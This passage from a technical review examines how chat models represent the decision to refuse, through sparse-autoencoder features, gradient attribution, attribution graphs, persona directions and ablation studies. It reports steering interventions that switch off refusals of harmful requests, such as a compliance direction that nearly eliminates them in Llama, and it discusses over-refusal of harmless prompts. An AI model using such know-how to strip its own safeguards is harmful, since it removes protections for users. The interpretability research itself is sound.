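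### When the request is harmless

Over-refusal gives a way to study refusal features when the request contains no real harm. At a 2025 workshop, Deng, Nie and colleagues presented *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, which selects features by what they do rather than by when they are active. The researchers added the direction of each sparse feature to the model and measured two things: how often it then gave harmful answers, and how often it refused harmless requests. They sorted the features into three types and described what each type responds to in Llama-3.1-8B:

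| Type | Effect of adding the feature | Typical text on which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Most harmful answers | Symbols, special characters, non-English characters |
| Safe compliance | Few harmful answers and few refusals of harmless requests | Sentence structure |
| Refusal trigger | Many refusals of harmless requests | Political content, blame, other negative or sensitive topics |

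None of these descriptions mentions apologizing or declining. The refusal triggers look like properties of a request, so they would be upstream of any decision. Selecting features by their effect produced quite different candidates from selecting features that fire on the text of a refusal.

Deng and colleagues report that adding a single safe-compliance feature reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability. A feature could do this without distinguishing mistaken refusals from correct ones, if it weakened the signal to refuse on every request. For example, suppose the model refuses when the sum of many signals is above 1, and this sum is 2.0 for a dangerous request and 1.2 for a harmless one that it refuses by mistake. Subtracting 0.4 from both leaves 1.6 and 0.8, so the model still refuses the dangerous request but now answers the harmless one. The feature would need no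 information about harm and could as easily encode sentence structure.

There is some evidence that over-refused requests are borderline in this way. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (2025) places them in a boundary region between the representations of benign and malicious requests. The model may therefore represent some harm even when the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues' results separate harm from refusal more clearly, since most of the refused harmless prompts resembled accepted harmless ones in the model's representations at the end of the instruction. To use over-refusal as a test of decision features, researchers would need to measure the harm signal on each prompt rather than assume it is zero.

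### What feature labels can tell

Shabalin and colleagues labelled each of their two features based on the texts where it was most active. Such a label is evidence of what is present when the feature is strongly active, but not of what the feature does. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations described the contexts where features were active well, but could fail to predict the effects of steering.

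Researchers can instead label a feature by what the model writes under steering, as with the philosophy feature, but that label may be just as incomplete. The philosophy feature was also active on at least two tokens of a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. In the test on 250 prompts, clamping it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to 34% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 5.8% to 30%. A reader could not have predicted both changes from either label, "philosophy" or "refusal". The model may have gone off topic on all kinds of prompts, and the judge may have counted some of those answers as refusals.

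An "apology" label makes it particularly unclear whether a feature encodes the decision to refuse. The feature could be responding to the word "sorry", helping to produce it, or encoding a decision to decline, and all three would be strong during apologies. To distinguish them, the examples would need to include refusals without apologies and apologies without refusals, such as "I'm sorry to hear that your lights are stuck on." Top examples rarely provide these contrasts because they show only where the feature is strongest.

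The features are also unreliable units. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that weak activations often seem uninterpretable, and that absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, can distort features. For example, a refusal feature might not fire on refusals about weapons because another feature covers those cases, and its top examples would not reveal the gap. A larger autoencoder may also split one concept into several narrower features.

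Smith and colleagues tested how well sparse features detect harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a prompt harmful even when the model would have answered it, so the task concerns harm rather than refusal. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, including on new kinds of prompts. No single sparse feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

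A probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction probably lost some of the relevant information. Alternatively, the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, and the successful probe may combine many concepts. Smith and colleagues leave both explanations open.

Failing to find a decision feature in a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has no internal decision to refuse. The feature may be missing because of the autoencoder's training data. Web text made up 86% of O'Brien and colleagues' data, and He and colleagues used only educational web pages, which probably contain few refusals by a chat model. The method's assumptions could also be the reason. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, note that the usual sparsity objective treats features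 as independent, which can fit poorly if refusal depends on many of them together.

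## Tracing refusal back to earlier features

A label such as "apology" doesn't show where a sparse feature sits in the chain of causes, so researchers can start from the refusal and work backwards to the features that change it. In the toy model, zeroing the harm feature lowered the decision feature but not vice versa, which showed that harm was upstream. In a real model, a researcher first has to work out which of many thousands of features to zero.

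### Ranking features by estimated effect

Patching every feature would take a separate run for each one. Using a gradient takes much less computation because it gives the slope of an output with respect to every activation at once, so a researcher can estimate the effect of each patch without running it.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method on chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared two runs on the same harmful prompt. In the ordinary run the model begins its refusal with "I". In the other run the refusal direction is missing, and the model begins with some other word $y$. Their output measure was

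$$m = P(y) - P(\text{"I"})$$

The indirect effect of feature $i$ is the change in $m$ when its activity $f_i$ takes the value from the second run. The gradient estimates it as

$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{ablated}} - f_i^{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

If a feature falls from 4 to 1 between the runs and the slope is −0.05, the estimate is $-0.05 \times (-3) = 0.15$. Lowering the feature makes the other word more likely, so the feature seems to support the refusal.

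Ranking all features this way worked poorly. In Gemma, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax, probably because the score depends on a single pair of first words. Yeo and colleagues therefore considered only the ten features in each layer whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects. This removes irrelevant features, but it can also remove real causes. For example, it would probably miss a harm feature that is at right angles to the refusal direction but drives it through a later layer. The researchers acknowledge that the restriction may not be ideal.

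### Suppressing harm features and measuring refusal features

To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search on each of seven categories of harmful questions, such as fraud and physical harm. They called a feature a refusal feature if it appeared in the results for all seven categories, and a harm feature if it appeared for only some. Gemma had 7 refusal features and Llama had 10.

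This sorting is a reasonable first step, but it would also put a feature for general danger in the refusal group, because that feature would appear in all seven categories. Some of the shared features have labels about caution or approval, but one in Llama has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict. The "refusal" group may therefore include features that detect harm in general.

The researchers then multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where these are strongest. If $A$ is the activity of the refusal features, the suppression rate is

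$$\frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

As a control, they did the same with random sets containing 100 times as many features. The table shows averages over the seven categories.

| Model | Suppression from harm features | Suppression from random features | Drop in probability of "I" from harm features | Drop from random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
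| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the harm features by −3 cut the refusal features' activity by about half. But this does more than remove the harm features, since an activity of 2 becomes −6, far outside the usual range. The result therefore doesn't mean that harm features normally supply half of the refusal signal. The control is also weaker than its size suggests, because most of the random features were probably at zero, and multiplying zero by −3 changes nothing.

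To establish that the harm features come first, a study must also show that they don't depend on the refusal features. If suppressing the refusal features also weakened the harm features, each group could be affecting the other, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for some pairs of directions. Yeo and colleagues don't report this reverse test, but later tokens in a transformer can't affect earlier ones, which settles part of the order. In one request, a feature for risky behaviour was active on the word "overdosing", while the refusal features peaked on the template tokens after the request, where they couldn't change the activity on "overdosing". The order is less certain for harm features that are also active on the template tokens, since the features come from many different layers.

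Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the harm features act through the refusal features, by changing the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. In Llama, this had little effect on refusal. Changing the harm features without holding the refusal features fixed had lowered the probability of "I", so their influence in Llama seems to pass mostly through the refusal features. In Gemma, changing the harm features had a larger effect even when the refusal features were held fixed. The researchers think some of Gemma's harm features influence refusal directly from the last template tokens.

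Harm features can also stay active when refusal features weaken. The researchers compared disguised harmful requests that the models answered with plainly worded versions of the same requests that the models refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised versions, while the harm features were only 10% weaker. In Gemma, they were 73% and 49% weaker, respectively. Gemma therefore seems to have detected much less of the harm in the disguised requests, whereas Llama still detected most of it and answered anyway. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

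### The gradient of the refusal direction

Yeo and colleagues built on an earlier gradient study that had found harm-related features upstream of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers behind it examined single prompts. They took the strength of the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ at layer 15, on the last template token, and calculated its gradient with respect to the residual stream at layer 5:

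$$R = \hat{r} \cdot x_{\text{last}}^{(15)}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_{x_t^{(5)}} R$$

The vector $g_t$ is the direction in which a small change at token $t$ would raise the refusal signal fastest. A sparse feature whose own direction $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ is similar to $g_t$ should therefore raise it too. The researchers scored each feature by adding up the dot products over all the tokens of the prompt:

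$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t W^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot g_t$$

One prompt was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model answers without objection. The most influential feature was for sexual content, and features for sexual violence and domination also scored highly. All three fit harmful readings of the request. The features with the most negative scores included ones for greetings and farewells, which fit an innocent reading.

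The score is only a prediction, so the researchers tested it by steering. When they added the sexual-content feature at layer 5, at about the greatest strength it reaches on ordinary text, the model refused to help with hugging and gave a reason that matched the feature. On a prompt about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, adding an infectious-disease feature made the model refuse, citing a potentially dangerous pathogen. The researchers steered only on the prompt, so the feature could not act on the words of the answer as the model wrote them. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal.

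Adding the refusal direction produced refusals with different reasons, so the early features seem to carry specific content that the refusal direction lacks or represents less precisely. But this doesn't show what the refusal direction encodes. A sexual-content feature would come before both a general harm representation and a decision to refuse, so the gradient could have been traced back from either.

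The sexual-content feature did not cause a refusal in the ordinary run, because the model did not refuse. The score measures what would happen if the feature became stronger. To explain a refusal that occurred, a researcher has to multiply each feature's slope by its actual activity. A feature with a slope of 2 and an activity of 0 contributed nothing, while one with a slope of 0.1 and an activity of 5 contributed about 0.5.

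The evidence comes from three prompts that the researchers wrote to be near the border between answering and refusing. They found that the method is sensitive to phrasing, and they don't expect it to produce such readable features on prompts far from that border.

### Where gradients mislead

A gradient is a first-order estimate. It assumes that the slope at the current activation continues in a straight line:

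$$R(x + \alpha v) \approx R(x) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla R(x)$$

This linear estimate is accurate for small changes, but removing a feature or adding it at full strength is a large change. When the researchers steered with the top features for the hugging prompt, the refusal signal peaked at a strength of about 10 to 30, whereas a linear estimate would have had it keep rising.

Saturation causes the opposite error, in which the gradient misses a real cause. Suppose the refusal signal grows with a harm feature $f$ up to 1 and then stays there:

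$$R = \min(f, 1)$$

On a plainly dangerous request, $f$ might be 3. The slope there is 0, so the gradient predicts that removing the feature will have no effect, but removing it lowers $R$ from 1 to 0. This may be one reason the method works best near the border, where the signal has not levelled off.

Yeo and colleagues use integrated gradients to reduce the problem, averaging the slope at ten points between the two runs. In the saturated example, ten evenly spaced points would be 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The slope is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −0.9, close to the true effect of −1.

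Averaging doesn't help if the output is a poor measure of refusal. Even a perfect estimate of a feature's effect on the word "I" covers only one word, so Yeo and colleagues also changed the selected features and examined whole answers. Interventions can fail too, because backup features may hide the effect of an ablation, but they don't depend on a linear approximation.

### From specific harms to a general signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

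Ranking identifies influential features but doesn't show the routes through which they act. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using 30 million sparse features. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose edges show how strongly each feature affects later ones. Error nodes represent what the second network failed to reproduce.

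In the graph for a direct request to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features that respond to the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, the dangerous-weapon features activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. This cluster promotes "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals.

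In this graph, the model refuses because it combines the word "bomb" with what the user wants to do and the fact that a user is asking. Another prompt from the same paper asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise them together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated connections between features across prompts in general. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, were active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, the stage before a model learns to converse. These features fed into more general "harmful request" features, which were active mainly when a user asked an assistant for something harmful. Refusal features were deeper in the model. When they trained their sparse network only on pretraining text, it contained very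 few refusal features.

They suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects these to a general signal that leads to refusal. This would explain Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Across 200 harmful prompts, the researchers found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. They grouped these features by hand into several loose clusters, which suggests that refusal involves more than a single yes-or-no signal. The cluster that promotes "I" contains features for both harmful requests and refusals. The general "harmful request" features would still be harm representations, since responding to many kinds of danger is different from determining whether the model refuses.

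Attribution graphs also have large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and caution that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. They treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features in that model. Some of these tests confirm little, because the procedure guarantees certain effects between early features. The researchers put the most weight on changes in the model's answers.

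Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on a request about bombs in which the user spelled out "bomb" letter by letter. Claude refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. Tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes, so the cause of the refusal remained unknown.

Even so, the word "make" seemed to matter little in the graph, which supported the prediction that replacing it with "detect" would not change the response. Claude did refuse the harmless version, saying that it does not provide advice about creating explosives, although the request was about detecting them. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the features behind the word "creating" became inactive, and the model mentioned bomb detection instead. The stated reason was therefore downstream of the refusal, whereas in the hugging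 example it reflected a feature that had caused the refusal. A model's explanation can be a clue to why it refused, but confirming this requires an intervention.

### A compliant persona as a later influence

Besides harm features, a model's persona can affect whether it refuses. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* describes a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding it at layer 20 reduced refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. The researchers propose that the model computes the refusal signal in earlier layers and that persona then controls whether the signal reaches the answer, so "downstream" in the title applies only to the refusal the user sees.

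One argument comes from an experiment that tried to restore refusal in Llama by adding the refusal direction while the persona direction was still being added. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona direction enters, left the refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised it to 65.5%.

Persona blocking the signal at a later layer could explain the failure at layer 14, but the model may also have simply broken down. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of the answers as unsafe, while a second judge found almost no harmful information in them. Yeo and colleagues give examples in which Llama Guard marks meaningless text as unsafe, so these answers may be meaningless too. The persona researchers acknowledge that adding refusal early can introduce a separate failure, and they base their main claim on a different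 test.

In that test they added the persona direction at layer 20 and removed it by ablation at a single layer.

| Condition | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
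| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

The results at layers 18 and 20 follow almost entirely from the experiment's design. At layer 18 the researchers have not yet added the direction, so there is nothing to remove. At layer 20 they add it and immediately remove it, which nearly restores the original activation. The later layers are more informative. Removing the direction at layer 22 still restores most refusals, but removing it at layer 24 restores far fewer, so much of the added direction's effect must arise in the few layers after 20. But because the researchers add the direction at layer 20, the experiment can't show whether persona also affects refusal in earlier layers during an ordinary run.

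It is also doubtful that the direction represents a persona. The researchers computed it by contrasting instructions to answer every question fully and directly with instructions to withhold information, evade or refuse, so it could just as well represent a decision to comply. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it isn't the refusal direction reversed, but the two aren't necessarily independent.

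Even when the model stopped refusing, it usually did not help. In Llama, judges found harmful content in 42.2% of the answers given under the persona direction. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. The model remained coherent on 50 harmless prompts, so the damage depended on the request. The experiment shows that an added signal can stop refusals after layer 20, but it is weaker evidence that persona controls refusal in normal use.

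### Restoring endorsement without restoring refusal

If one property of a request causes refusal, removing that property should reduce refusals and restoring it should bring them back. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Question, Then Affirm* for endorsement, meaning whether a message asserts a harmful claim or merely raises it. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B such claims as a statement, as a question, and as the same question followed by "Yes". Across 108 sets of matched prompts, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions with "Yes", so adding "Yes" only partly restored the refusals.

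The researchers restored endorsement by changing the text, without intervening on any feature inside the model. To check that this had worked, they looked at 13 sets where the model refused the statement but not the plain question or the version with "Yes". All 13 answers to the version with "Yes" endorsed the original claim, whereas none of the 12 valid answers to the plain question did, so in these sets the change restored endorsement without restoring refusal.

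Inside the model, however, adding "Yes" only partly restored the refusal signal. Xu and colleagues measured a refusal direction at layer 52 of 64 in 105 further examples. Turning the statement into a question weakened the direction in 99 of them, and adding "Yes" recovered 63% of the loss. That can easily be too little to make the model refuse again. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 1, and the signal is 1.2 for the statement and 0.6 for the question. Recovering 63% of the loss raises the signal to about 0.98, so the model still doesn't refuse.

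To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers used the 13 selected sets again. They took the activations at the last 21 positions of the prompt and subtracted those for the question with "Yes" from those for the statement:

$$m = z(\text{statement}) - z(\text{question with "Yes"})$$

Adding $m$ while the model read the question with "Yes" restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. This is not very surprising, because adding $m$ amounts to replacing the activations at those positions with those from the statement, which encode the harm, the decision and the wording together.

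The researchers also split $m$ into two parts. The part along the direction of change between the statement and the plain question restored refusal in 11 cases on its own. Neither the rest of $m$ nor random directions of matching size restored refusal in any case. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the effective part at the last two positions, it restored refusal in only one case. The form of the question therefore seems to have lowered refusal by weakening the refusal signal, and "Yes" did not strengthen that signal enough.

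The refusal direction may partly encode whether a prompt is a statement or a question. The researchers derived it by taking the difference of means between refused and answered prompts in a set of statements and questions. The model was more likely to refuse the statements, so the direction would also capture that contrast. This could account for some of the overlap between the refusal direction and the change from statement to question, but it would not explain why adding the difference makes the model refuse.

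The result is compatible with harm being upstream of refusal. An affirmed question carries the same message as a statement, but the researchers judged endorsement from the model's answers, so the internal harm representation may also have recovered only partly. Alternatively, the harm representation may have recovered fully while the question form still lowered refusal by a separate route. Measuring the harm representation in all three forms would help distinguish these possibilities.

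The effect extended beyond the 13 selected cases. Xu and colleagues averaged $m$ over them and added the average to 15 new examples that the model had answered. The model then refused 11 of them, compared with at most 2 for random vectors of the same size. It refused only 2 of 26 harmless prompts that it had previously answered, so adding the average does not make it refuse everything.

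## Ablations that change nothing because other features take over

If ablating a refusal feature leaves the model's refusals unchanged, the feature may be a by-product, or the rest of the model may have compensated for its loss, as the backup decision $d'$ did in the toy model. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the hydra effect. Most of the evidence for it comes from simpler tasks than refusal, in which the model only has to produce one correct word.

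### How a model makes up for a loss

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters the beginnings of factual statements and measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word.
- The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt.

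For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output also removes whatever later layers would have computed from it. When the researchers ablated attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 added more to the predicted word's logit, and some later MLP layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less. On average, later layers compensated only partially.

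Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap between the two effects into a measure for single attention heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

DE is the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

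Possibly 30% of this repair requires no other component to take over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and amplifies whatever is left. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

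If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5. A smaller drop than expected in the logit of "I" therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has a backup for refusal.

### Backups and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of backup in the small model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary" as the next word. Ablating all three only lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight other heads increase their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

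Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activity, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. The difference appears only when a researcher removes the main components $S$ and then measures how much the effect of ablating a candidate $u$ has grown:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

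In the toy model with a backup, ablating $d'$ alone leaves the wording signal at 1, but ablating it after $d$ lowers the signal from 1 to 0. The effect of ablating $d'$ therefore grows by 1, while the effect of ablating the by-product $s$ does not grow.

The word "dormant" may be misleading, however. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating parts, which it calls counterweights, are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the main signal. Ablation removes that signal and so weakens their opposition.

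To test this, they had four models judge statements true or false and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal instead of just deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value from the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

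If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the component opposes the verdict by 2 in the intact model and supports it by 4 when the main signal is reversed. A backup that switched on only after a certain loss would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. On the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could reach also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

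Neither task involves refusal, but the idea suggests another reason why an ablation might not change refusal. A component that normally suppresses refusal could become less active when the refusal signal disappears. The model could then still refuse, even though the ablated feature had been a cause of refusal and there was no second copy of the decision.

The formula also shows how much ordinary ablations can differ in strength. In the earlier example, the direction averages 12 on harmful prompts and 8 on harmless ones, so the midpoint is 10 and setting the direction to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -5$, far outside the range where the straight line held. Setting another feature to 0 could correspond to a very different $\lambda$, so the two effects would not be directly comparable.

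### Silent features that matter for refusal

In a 2026 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Prakash and colleagues looked for redundancy in refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with sparse features close to the refusal direction and, for each prompt, pruned them to a smaller set that changed the outcome when ablated together. Across all prompts, these sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. With the features ablated, the models answered about 70% and 33% of 861 harmful prompts, respectively.

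Seventy-seven of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features had been at zero on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so testing these features one at a time would have made them look irrelevant. But leaving them out of the joint ablation cut the number of prompts on which it worked from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma.

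The likely explanation is that removing the active features switches on the silent ones, which then help preserve the refusal. Prakash and colleagues checked this by ablating only the active features and measuring the silent ones. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active on template tokens, almost all of them on the beginning-of-text token.

The marker comes before the request, so a feature active on it carries no information about whether the user wants a bomb or a cake recipe. The feature can still influence the answer through attention, but it cannot be a second representation of the request's harm or encode a decision about that request. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, so some of them could respond to the request.

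Amplifying these features on the first token of harmless prompts gave some evidence that they can cause refusal in Gemma. The model called meditation potentially harmful at a low steering strength and refused to discuss it at a higher one. Llama did not refuse, but sometimes produced a string of "no". The researchers show only five prompts, and stronger steering made both models incoherent.

They then looked for features that interact, using a small statistical model called a factorization machine. It predicts whether a prompt is harmful from the feature activities $x_i$:

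$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

The last term lets two features count for more, or less, together than they do separately. Adding features whose vectors $v_i$ are similar to those of the features already found increased the totals to 556 in Llama and 2,702 in Gemma. But this model is trained on ordinary runs. When a feature is at zero, every term that contains it is also zero, so the fit cannot show what the feature would do after an ablation. The model also predicts harm rather than refusal, so the interactions it finds are only candidates for causal interactions.

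In Gemma, ablating the original set switched off all the added features, while ablating only the added features changed the outcome on just 8 prompts. The added features look like by-products of the original set, though that set was still intact in the second test and could have made up for their loss. In Llama, ablating only the added features changed the outcome on 330 of 372 prompts, and ablating either group weakened the other. The two groups therefore seem to depend on each other, rather than one being a backup for the other.

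General damage to the model may explain part of the Llama result. Ablating the features raised its prediction loss on general text from 2.46 to 3.35 (a perplexity increase from about 12 to 29), while ablating the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. But the number of features removed does not explain the effect, because removing as many randomly chosen active features changed the outcome on no prompts in Llama and only five in Gemma.

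Choosing features by when they fire cannot pick out the silent features, which stay at zero until another feature is removed. Prakash and colleagues selected features by how many tokens they were active on, an approach adapted from O'Brien and colleagues, and ablating those features changed the outcome on at most 10% of prompts in Gemma and 7% in Llama.

### Features whose effect is known in advance

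Nobody knows beforehand whether ablating a refusal feature should have an effect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose features for which the expected effect is clear. Each is active on a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants, so ablating it should lower the model's logit for that word.

The researchers ablated one feature at a time in seven combinations of a model and an autoencoder family, covering 208 layers. In 178 layers, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated other features of similar activity. Of the 30 layers without a significant effect, 24 came from the smallest model tested, Gemma-3-1B. Results for that model varied by autoencoder family, with significant effects in 18 of 25 layers for one and 9 of 26 for another.

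The layer also affected where the damage appeared. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers mostly changed the output directly, lowering the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablations in the first quarter. The early ablations changed the computation that followed, disrupting later layers about 7 to 16 times as much as the late ones did. The logit pattern did not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest average drop, 1.83, came from layer 1 and ablations in layer 30 lowered the logit by only 0.11.

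For refusal, the change in the first word's logit is therefore a poor way to rank features from different layers. An early harm feature could have little effect on the logit for "I" but a large effect on features in the middle of the model, while a late wording feature could do the opposite. Small effects can also be real, since the average drop in some early layers of Gemma-2-9B was only about 0.01 logits but still statistically significant.

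Cho and colleagues also measured how often a word kept roughly its original rank among the model's possible next words. They applied the logit lens in the same layer after ablation and counted the word as "recovered" if its rank number had no more than doubled. Words recovered 96% to 98% of the time with the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, compared with 62% to 71% for another family on two Gemma 2 models.

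This high rate suggests that other features in the same layer still carry the word, but it does not show that later features take over. Unrelated control features scored nearly 100% because removing them hardly affected the word. In Llama, the word's logit fell significantly in 31 of 32 layers despite the 98% recovery rate. A researcher who looked only at ranks could therefore report a null result for an ablation that clearly affected logits.

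The difference between families may also come partly from the models. The study used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and had no other autoencoders for them. On the Gemma models, the researchers could compare two families using features for the same words. Recovery rates were similar, at 67.5% and 65.6%, but ablation disrupted later layers almost twice as much with one family as with the other. For the word "al" in one layer, ablation lowered the logit by 0.38 with one autoencoder and by 2.72 with the other.

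Ablating a feature measures the part of a signal that one autoencoder has assigned to that feature. If another autoencoder for the same model divides a refusal signal among five features, removing any one of them may have no effect.

### What a sound null result needs

Before calling a feature a by-product, a researcher has to ablate it together with features that might replace it. Testing every combination is impractical, since even the 110 Llama features form 5,995 pairs. The researcher can instead follow Gong and colleagues by removing the suspected cause once and testing which other features have become more important.

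Removing many features can stop refusals just by damaging the model, so the joint ablation needs matched controls. Gong and colleagues compared the three main GPT-2 heads with other sets of three that caused similar damage. Removing the three main heads identified the backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other sets scored 0.40 on average.

The next step is to check which features become active after the ablation and whether they preserve the behaviour. The researcher ablates the original feature again while holding the newly active ones at their values from before the first ablation. If refusal now stops, the newly active features were compensating for the loss. In GPT-2, holding the eight backups fixed lowered the correct name's logit by another 0.57. Prakash and colleagues' joint ablation was effectively the same test, because the silent features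 were at zero before the ablation. The test also works for a counterweight, because holding it fixed keeps it suppressing refusal.

A null result needs a positive control, an ablation that should have an effect if the experiment is working. One option is to remove the refusal direction, using the same prompts and scoring. If the model still refuses, the experiment cannot show that another feature is irrelevant.

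A harder control would be a model with known redundancy. Concept cones suggest that many directions can control refusal, but *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train redundancy into a model. The researchers repeatedly find a direction that controls refusal, remove it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to keep refusing without them. They aim for several directions that can each trigger refusal, so ablating one should change little. A method that labels these directions as by-products would be unreliable on ordinary models too.

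## Refusals for different reasons and in different words

Ablating a feature only on harmful requests tests only one kind of refusal, however careful the ablation. Chat models also decline because they cannot open a recording, because a question doesn't specify its subject, or because they do not know the answer. According to two of the six marks, a decision to refuse should be involved in refusals for all of these reasons and should not determine their wording.

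### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues built a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two cover tasks that a text model cannot do and questions that treat it as a person, and two more cover requests that are incomplete or too vague to answer. The last, from XSTest, is supposed to cover harmless requests that models refuse by mistake, but the description of the data suggests that its prompts are XSTest's unsafe ones.

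For each category, the researchers took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, and computed a difference of means on the template token just before the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, at layer 20, some of the resulting directions were nearly parallel and others had little in common:

| Categories compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
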